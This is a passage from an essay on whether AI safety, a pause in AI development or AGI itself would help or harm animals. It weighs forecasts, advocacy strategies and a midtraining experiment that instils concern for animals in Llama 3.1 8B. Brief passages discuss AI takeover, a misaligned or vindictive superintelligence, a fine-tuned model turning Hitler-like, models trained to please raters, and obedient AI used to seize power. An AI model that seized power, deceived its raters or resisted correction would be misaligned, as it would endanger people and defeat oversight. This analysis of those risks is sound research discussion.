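AI safety could still be good for animals overall if it helped wild animals enough to make up for this. Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones, but Buhler says the benefit depends on how many of them humans would help, and how much. He argues that an AI takeover would solve the whole problem of farming, whereas even well-meaning humans would probably relieve only a small part of the suffering in the wild.

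One reply to this argument is that a takeover might be much worse for animals than Buhler assumes. Dickens mentioned a vindictive superintelligence that fills the universe with animal-like beings that do nothing but suffer, and even a small chance of that could outweigh everything that happens on farms. Another reply is that if most animals' lives are worth living, as some people think, a takeover that killed animals along with humans would be a loss for the animals too.

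Safety work may also improve futures in which humanity would have survived anyway, by changing how AI treats nonhumans. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, as the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey thought, those are nine futures in ten. Buhler accepts this possibility, but he thinks the effect on human survival is probably larger. He concludes only that nobody has shown AI safety to be good for animals, not that it is bad for them.

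### Whether to take the gamble

Katz described two ways in which AGI might go well for humans. It could help people make better decisions, which he thought would bring help to wild animals much sooner, or it could make the decisions itself. If AGI made the decisions, it might correct the biases and inconsistencies in human values, which he expected to lead to more concern for animals, or it might lock those values in as they are. He thought AGI was more likely to make the decisions itself, and that correction and lock-in were then about equally probable. He put the chance of a good outcome for animals at 20%.

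That figure is lower than his scenarios imply. If there is a 70% chance that AGI makes the decisions, and a 50% chance of lock-in if it does, then the chance of lock-in is 35% and the chance of an outcome he considers good is 65%. Katz did say that he probably didn't know enough about AGI to assign probabilities.

He was more definite that he wouldn't accept a 20% chance of winning everything against an 80% chance of losing everything, and building AGI felt to him very close to that. He called it "a terrible gamble" and hoped nobody would conclude from the debate's results that effective altruists thought it worth taking.

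At a given probability, whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much animals would gain from a good outcome and how much they would lose from a bad one, both compared with a world that carries on as it is. At 20%, the gamble breaks even only if the gain is four times the loss. At Liedholm's 30%, the gain must be about 2.3 times the loss. At 70%, the figure Kankyoku and Dickens both gave, the gamble is worth taking even if the gain is only half the loss.

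People who reject the gamble today might accept it later if the odds improved. If a bad lock-in would last thousands of years, making it even slightly less likely could outweigh an extra year of factory farming.

Liedholm's view of timing supports waiting. He expects that if AGI arrives within about five years and goes well for humans, it will do so only narrowly, leaving little time to make sure it also goes well for animals. Dylan Richardson, who also expects values to lock in, was less hopeful about what people would do with extra time. He thought animal advocates face higher barriers than earlier social movements did, and meat consumption is rising in developing countries. If attitudes are barely improving, a delay of a year or two would mostly mean another year or two of factory farming.

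Katz's opposition to the gamble also depends on his view that, without AGI, people would most likely come to care more about animals gradually, perhaps including wild ones. But he wrote that if the movement to help wild animals is going to fail anyway, even a lock-in of present values doesn't look that bad, and the other outcomes look very good.

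## What effective altruists do with these arguments (2025 to 2026)

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum can choose where to work, which charity to fund and which campaign to join, though hardly any of them can choose when AGI arrives. They have drawn at least five courses of action from the debate, and some people combine several.

| Course of action | What it assumes | What would undermine it |
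|---|---|---|
| Advocate a pause | Campaigning makes a pause likelier, and a later AGI would be safer or kinder | A pause that helps careless developers, or an aligned AI that is still bad for animals |
| Make AI systems care about animals | The values of today's models carry over to powerful ones | Later training that erases them |
| Favour animal projects that pay off before AGI | AGI is near, and nobody can predict what will last beyond it | AGI that takes decades |
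| Continue ordinary advocacy | AGI is far off, or persuading people will still matter after it | Changes so large that laws and pledges lose their force |
| Develop meat alternatives without hastening AGI | Human scientists and existing AI tools can make them cheap enough | AGI that arrives first and does the work much faster |

### How far ahead to plan

Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, asked Ben West how transformative AI should affect advocates' work. Lizka Vaintrob joined him in her own time, and both mostly think about AI. They spent about three days on the question and, in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), tentatively concluded that radical changes to animal welfare work are "not yet warranted".

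They reached this conclusion while expecting AI to change almost everything about the world by about 2035. They think most of today's ways of helping animals would then stop working or have unpredictable effects, so they count a project's benefits after that change as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to think they would survive it. They also reject the argument that even a tiny chance of influencing a vast future must be worth taking, because they think an untested project could just as easily do harm.

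Their rule also lowers the value of ordinary campaigns. If McDonald's will honour its pledge on cage-free eggs for only ten more years, advocates should count only the suffering it prevents in those ten years. One estimate of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West apply a discount for AI, which they admit is oversimplified, and cut this to nine years. At a penalty of 10% a year, a benefit expected in five years keeps 59% of its value, and one in 20 years keeps 12%.

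Lewis Bollard questioned treating the later value as zero. He described six kinds of world possible in 2050. In three, the McDonald's pledge no longer matters because there are no physical humans, people eat quite different food, or nobody wants McDonald's. In the other three, McDonald's survives a radical change, AGI turns out to be more like the internet, or AGI never arrives. He didn't see why the first three were obviously more likely. If all six were equally likely and the pledge held in the last three, it would keep half its later value.

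West replied that even futures that sound normal are probably stranger than people imagine. Companies have already used a 40% rise in egg prices to excuse dropping their pledges, and the collapse of the old economic order would be a better excuse. He also doubted that battery cages would still be the most profitable way to make eggs in a world where McDonald's needs no workers, though whatever replaced them might be crueller. (Another reader pointed out that if AI changes little for animals, as in Bollard's last three worlds, there is little reason to fund special projects on AI and animals.)

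*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) takes a more urgent tone. Jamie Harris spent years working on farmed animals before moving towards AI safety and the welfare of AI systems. He argues that advocates who think transformative AI could arrive by about 2030 shouldn't carry on as before. Those who believe they can't influence what follows should look for faster results. Others could prepare for particular changes, influence AIs or the people who control them, build up skills and savings, protect AIs that might suffer, or work on AI safety for all sentient beings. He leaves open which of these is best. He accepts that people may carry on as before if they have considered the evidence and still expect transformative AI to take longer, or if their organisation is unusually well placed for long-term work.

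The two pieces differ less on practical steps than their titles suggest. Harris endorses several of Vaintrob and West's recommendations, including building flexible organisations, using AI in current campaigns and raising money from donors who have invested in AI. But he is least hopeful about seeking immediate results, because doing so could make it less likely that factory farming is abolished before AGI. He thinks abolition would matter far more for the long-run future than a few years of reduced suffering would. Vaintrob and West would want a specific reason to believe that the effects of abolition would last.

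### Projects that pay off before AGI

Even successful animal campaigns can take years to help any animals. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (Hazo, 2025) compares these delays. Machines that stun animals before slaughter help as soon as a slaughterhouse or fishing boat installs them, as do machines that let hatcheries identify male chicks before they hatch. Cage-free eggs may require new barns, which can take years to build. If people eat less beef, the number of cattle may not fall for 18 to 22 months, because the animals that farmers will slaughter in that time are already alive. Hazo expects cultivated meat to be too slow to have much effect if AI timelines are short.

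The fastest projects aren't necessarily the best. Someone who works on corporate campaigns replied that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than the slaughter method does. Supplying slower-growing breeds used to take years because breeders had to build up several generations of stock, but the campaigner said supply could now expand in a year or two.

An example from the replies shows how the ranking of projects depends on when farming is expected to end. One project spares four animals a year for as long as farming lasts, and another spares five a year for ten years. If farming ends in 20 years, the first spares 80 animals and the second 50. If it ends in ten, the first spares 40 and the second still spares 50. A pause that delayed the end of farming from ten years to 12 would raise the first project's total to 48, close to the second's. So anyone who expects a pause has more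 reason to fund slow work like the first project.

### Whether AI excuses neglecting animals now

The researcher Seth Ariel Green argues that AI is no excuse for neglecting animals now, and he spends none of his working time preparing for AGI. He expects fear of accidents to hold AI back, as he thinks it did nuclear power. After about 70 years, some 440 nuclear plants supply roughly 9% of the world's electricity. He predicts that Western governments will tightly restrict AI after accidents or terrorism involving it kill dozens or hundreds of people. He would regret this, since he likes new technology and considers the retreat from nuclear power a great mistake.

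If he is right, AGI won't close the farms any time soon, and advocates who waited for it will have wasted their time. A formal pause would also do animals very little extra harm, because regulation would have delayed AGI anyway. But the comparison with nuclear power is weak because governments may fear that a rival with more advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage, whereas a country loses little when only its neighbours build nuclear plants.

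Green gives two further reasons that don't depend on this forecast. First, even if AI makes cultivated meat cheap, people will still have to persuade regulators, restaurants and shoppers to accept it. Second, even if AI leads to either human extinction or unlimited free cultivated meat by 2035, ending factory farming a day earlier would still prevent an enormous amount of suffering. The second reason is the strongest, because it holds whatever AI does later. It supports doing something for animals now, but it doesn't show that ordinary advocacy does more good than a campaign about AI.

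West thought Green underestimated how strange the world would become, but agreed that planning for slow progress can be reasonable because projects designed for short timelines are often more speculative. *a pessimistic perspective on animal welfare social change* is less hopeful. Its author, who is vegan, thinks that advocates could eventually overcome the barriers they face but that superintelligence may not leave them enough time.

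### Giving AI systems concern for animals

Many advocates who focus on AI want to change its values directly. They could ask companies to mention animals in the documents that guide a model's behaviour, write tests of how models reason about animals, or supply training data. Vaintrob and West think well-placed people may do some good this way, but wouldn't move money from other promising projects to fund this work.

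They question whether the changes would last, since companies may adopt entirely new training methods or remove a trait that annoys customers, such as refusing to explain how to cook veal. They also doubt that values will decide what happens. Farmers who care about animals still have to compete with those who don't, and AI systems may face similar pressures. Finally, a badly chosen value could backfire. If animal farming would otherwise have disappeared because it was no longer profitable, an AI with fixed ideas about good treatment of farmed animals might keep a reformed version going. For this reason, they prefer general principles to rules about particular animals, such as hens.

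*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* is also sceptical, but for a different reason. (Someone "AI-pilled" expects AI to transform the world.) It argues that what happens to humans will probably account for most of what is good or bad about the future, and that a universe of happy humans with hardly any animals would be at least 90% as good as one where today's animals flourished too. One reader replied that a superintelligence might reason the same way about a universe of happy AIs with hardly any humans.

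The post still gives two arguments for animal-specific work. The first is that concern for animals may be unusually easy to promote, since few people work on it and many would agree that AI should at least take animals seriously. The second is that training a model to be indifferent to animals might affect its other values. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on 90 statements about itself, such as having moved to Munich at 24 and owning a German Shepherd, and it began to act like Hitler. The author worries that customers will complain about AI lecturing them on meat, and that companies will respond by training it to be indifferent to animals. The model might then learn to follow popular opinion in general instead of learning good values with one exception. This is a conjecture that experiments could test.

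The post claims that the AI safety community already takes animals seriously. A critic disagreed, saying that people in AI safety often dismiss the subject by arguing that some humans care about animals, so an aligned AI will too. The critic thought this argument was probably correct but much too shallow given how much depends on it.

Advocates also have to decide what to ask for. Anima International now publishes a newsletter on aligning AI with animal welfare. One of its posts, *what would an animal aligned ai be aligned to*, warns that people can mean quite different things by "animal-aligned AI". What matters to an animal may also be alien to the humans who write the training data.

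### An experiment with animal-friendly training data

In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning tested whether concern for animals trained into a language model would last. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and the later training that teaches it to follow instructions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with about eight billion adjustable parameters.

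They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, write roughly 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports, using a template to vary the institution, subject and type of document. The documents presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions practise, and claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-humans. They never told the reader to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

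They then gave both copies a test they had written, called Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA). Its 26 questions cover subjects such as farming, wildlife management and fictional species. Another language model marks each answer as a pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply. One criterion is whether the answer acknowledges evidence that an animal can feel pain, and another is whether it suggests a practical way to reduce harm. A refusal to discuss animals scores badly.

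The researchers repeated the test after further training on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals.

| Ordinary training examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave a large advantage at first, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 examples and nearly all of it after 5,000, when the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe this loss accurately in their abstract, but they say in their list of contributions that the increase in compassion survives later training, which these results contradict. Oddly, the copy trained on questions became more compassionate as it learned unrelated tasks. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this happened because their questions and answers were structured differently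 from the ordinary examples, but they have not yet tested this.

Some other results were more encouraging. Although the animal documents never mentioned humans, models trained on them scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference persisted after further training. The researchers found no significant effect on tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to misuse or general ability. In a separate experiment, later training on example answers greatly reduced the ANIMA score, but later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, did not.

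The comparison between documents and questions was far from equal, because the first copy learned from about 5.1 million words and word fragments related to compassion and the second from about 190,000. The researchers studied only one small model and have not checked the automatic grader against human experts. They also made many statistical comparisons without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. A large company would add far more data at every stage, so the results don't show what would happen to a leading model.

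For animal advocates, the fading matters more than the initial score. If companies will train a model further after adding concern for animals, someone has to make sure that concern survives. Adding the documents earlier might help. Other researchers found that documents about AI being aligned had lasting effects when a model was trained on them before it learned to follow instructions, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh mostly trained a model that could already follow instructions.

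### Meat alternatives without AGI

People who want to help animals without hastening AGI can use existing AI tools. Masterson notes that developers of meat alternatives are exploring AI to improve extrusion, the process that gives plant protein a fibrous texture, and to make crops more reliable. Livestock farmers are buying AI too. The market for precision livestock farming was worth an estimated $7.5 billion in 2024, about a hundred times what investors put into cultivated meat companies in 2025, although sales and investment aren't directly comparable.

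Developing meat alternatives also strengthens the case for delaying AGI, because a delay would then be expected to add less animal suffering. In the earlier example, a 20% chance that narrower AI would end factory farming anyway reduced the expected added suffering of a one-year delay from 0.5·S to 0.3·S. If better research raised that chance to 30%, the figure would fall to 0.2·S.

Legal and cultural work would help whether AGI or ordinary research produced cultivated meat. Harris quotes a profile of factory farming by Benjamin Hilton, who suggests that people could help prevent a ban on the meat across the European Union, or find ways to make it satisfy religious dietary rules. If such work raised both chances by ten percentage points, the loss from delay would still be 0.3·S, but animals would be better off with or without the delay.

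The course fails if ordinary research is much too slow. Scientists might then spend 20 years on problems that AGI would solve in one, and their work would have helped few animals. For someone who expects AGI soon, preventing bans looks more likely to help than laboratory research, provided that laws still matter afterwards.

### Why Michael Dickens puts a pause first

Michael Dickens ranked about ten ways to improve the prospects of animals after transformative AI arrives and put advocating a pause in AI development first, though he says he holds the order only weakly. He already supports a pause because he thinks researchers are very far from solving alignment and that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He also expects a future with sentient beings in it to be good on balance, so he thinks preventing such a catastrophe would be good for animals too.

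A pause would also allow time for every other item on Dickens's list, including research on how to make a superintelligence care about animals. He thinks slower approaches to alignment are more likely to be good for animals than quick ones, which teach a model to say whatever human raters like. Many animal advocates also have useful campaigning skills. Holly Elmore had already moved from wild animal research to pause advocacy in 2023.

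Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, explains which future each kind of work assumes. If superintelligence is far off, people have time for moral philosophy and traditional animal advocacy. If it is near and alignment is on track, they should try to make the aligned AI care about all sentient beings. If it is near and alignment is not on track, he thinks none of that work will help unless someone first prevents a catastrophe. He doesn't want the whole movement to plan for only one future, though he thinks individuals often do better to specialise.

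A simple calculation shows why the third future favours a pause. Let a be the chance that developers solve alignment, and b the chance that an aligned AI is good for animals. If a misaligned AI leaves nothing of value, the chance of a good outcome is a × b. Dickens has put b at about 70%, so if a is 50%, the chance of a good outcome is about 35%. Raising a by one percentage point adds about 0.7 points to that chance, while raising b by one adds 0.5. Each point gained on alignment is therefore worth more, and a pause might raise both a and b. But if b is easier to change, working on AI's values could still do more good for the same money.

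Dickens acknowledges that a pause may be harder to achieve than the alternatives, and that an AI that arrives later may be no more considerate of animals. He guesses that it would be more considerate, but calls this highly uncertain. His ranking would also fail if human survival were bad for animals overall, as some of the writers who worry about space settlement fear. Raising a would then do harm unless b rose enough to compensate. A pause could also lower a if it put less careful developers in the lead. Vinding doubts that working toward a pause is among the best uses of people's time for reducing suffering, and he could be right even if a pause would do some good.

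James Faville challenged Dickens's three futures in a reply. He argued that even if little time remains, automated researchers might complete years of slow theoretical work. He also argued that solving alignment might not settle how the future goes, because someone could use an obedient AI to seize power. Finally, he thought that research on how rational agents make decisions could improve the behaviour of a misaligned AI. If so, other work would still have some value in Dickens's third future, and the case for prioritising a pause would be weaker.

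Dickens is more confident that influencing AI beats conventional animal advocacy. He roughly estimated that campaigning for animal-friendly language models does 100 to 1,000 times as much good for the same money. That estimate depends on models' trained concern for animals lasting until AI becomes powerful, which the midtraining experiment gives some reason to doubt.

### What an extra year or two would cost

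In 2026, AI companies themselves began to discuss delay and, in some cases, to practise it. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and in September it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That month Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally.

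The table illustrates what might be at stake for farmed animals. It assumes that the whole period adds to the wait for AGI, that 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any time, and that nothing else ends factory farming in the meantime. The first column lists the lowest and highest chances from the earlier forecasts, with the 50% used in most examples between them.

| Chance that AGI ends factory farming | One extra year | Two extra years |
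|---:|---:|---:|
| 32% | 7.4 billion animal-years | 14.7 billion animal-years |
| 50% | 11.5 billion animal-years | 23 billion animal-years |
| 99% | 22.8 billion animal-years | 45.5 billion animal-years |

These figures are averages over futures in which AGI would have closed the farms and futures in which it would not. They leave out fish. An estimated 77 to 124 billion farmed fish are killed each year. If there is a 50% chance that AGI would end fish farming too, a two-year delay would mean another 77 to 124 billion deaths in expectation.

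Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes AGI. With the chance at 50%, each extra year must reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point for someone who values avoiding a catastrophe at 50·S, or by one-eighth of a point for someone who values it at 400·S. Someone who thinks survival has no value or negative value would need some other benefit to justify the delay, such as a lower chance of permanent cruelty.

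A brief pause at one company would do animals much less harm. If it delayed AGI by two weeks, the expected harm at 50% would be about 440 million animal-years. The figure for OpenAI's pause in August is probably far smaller, because the company stopped only one kind of training and its competitors could continue.

Animal advocates could also reduce the harm that a longer delay would do to farmed animals. Two years is enough time to install stunning machines, expand the supply of slower-growing chickens and finish some cage-free barns. If such reforms made the average year on a factory farm 10% less bad, the delay would do 10% less harm. The reforms would also keep helping animals if AGI arrived and the farms stayed open.
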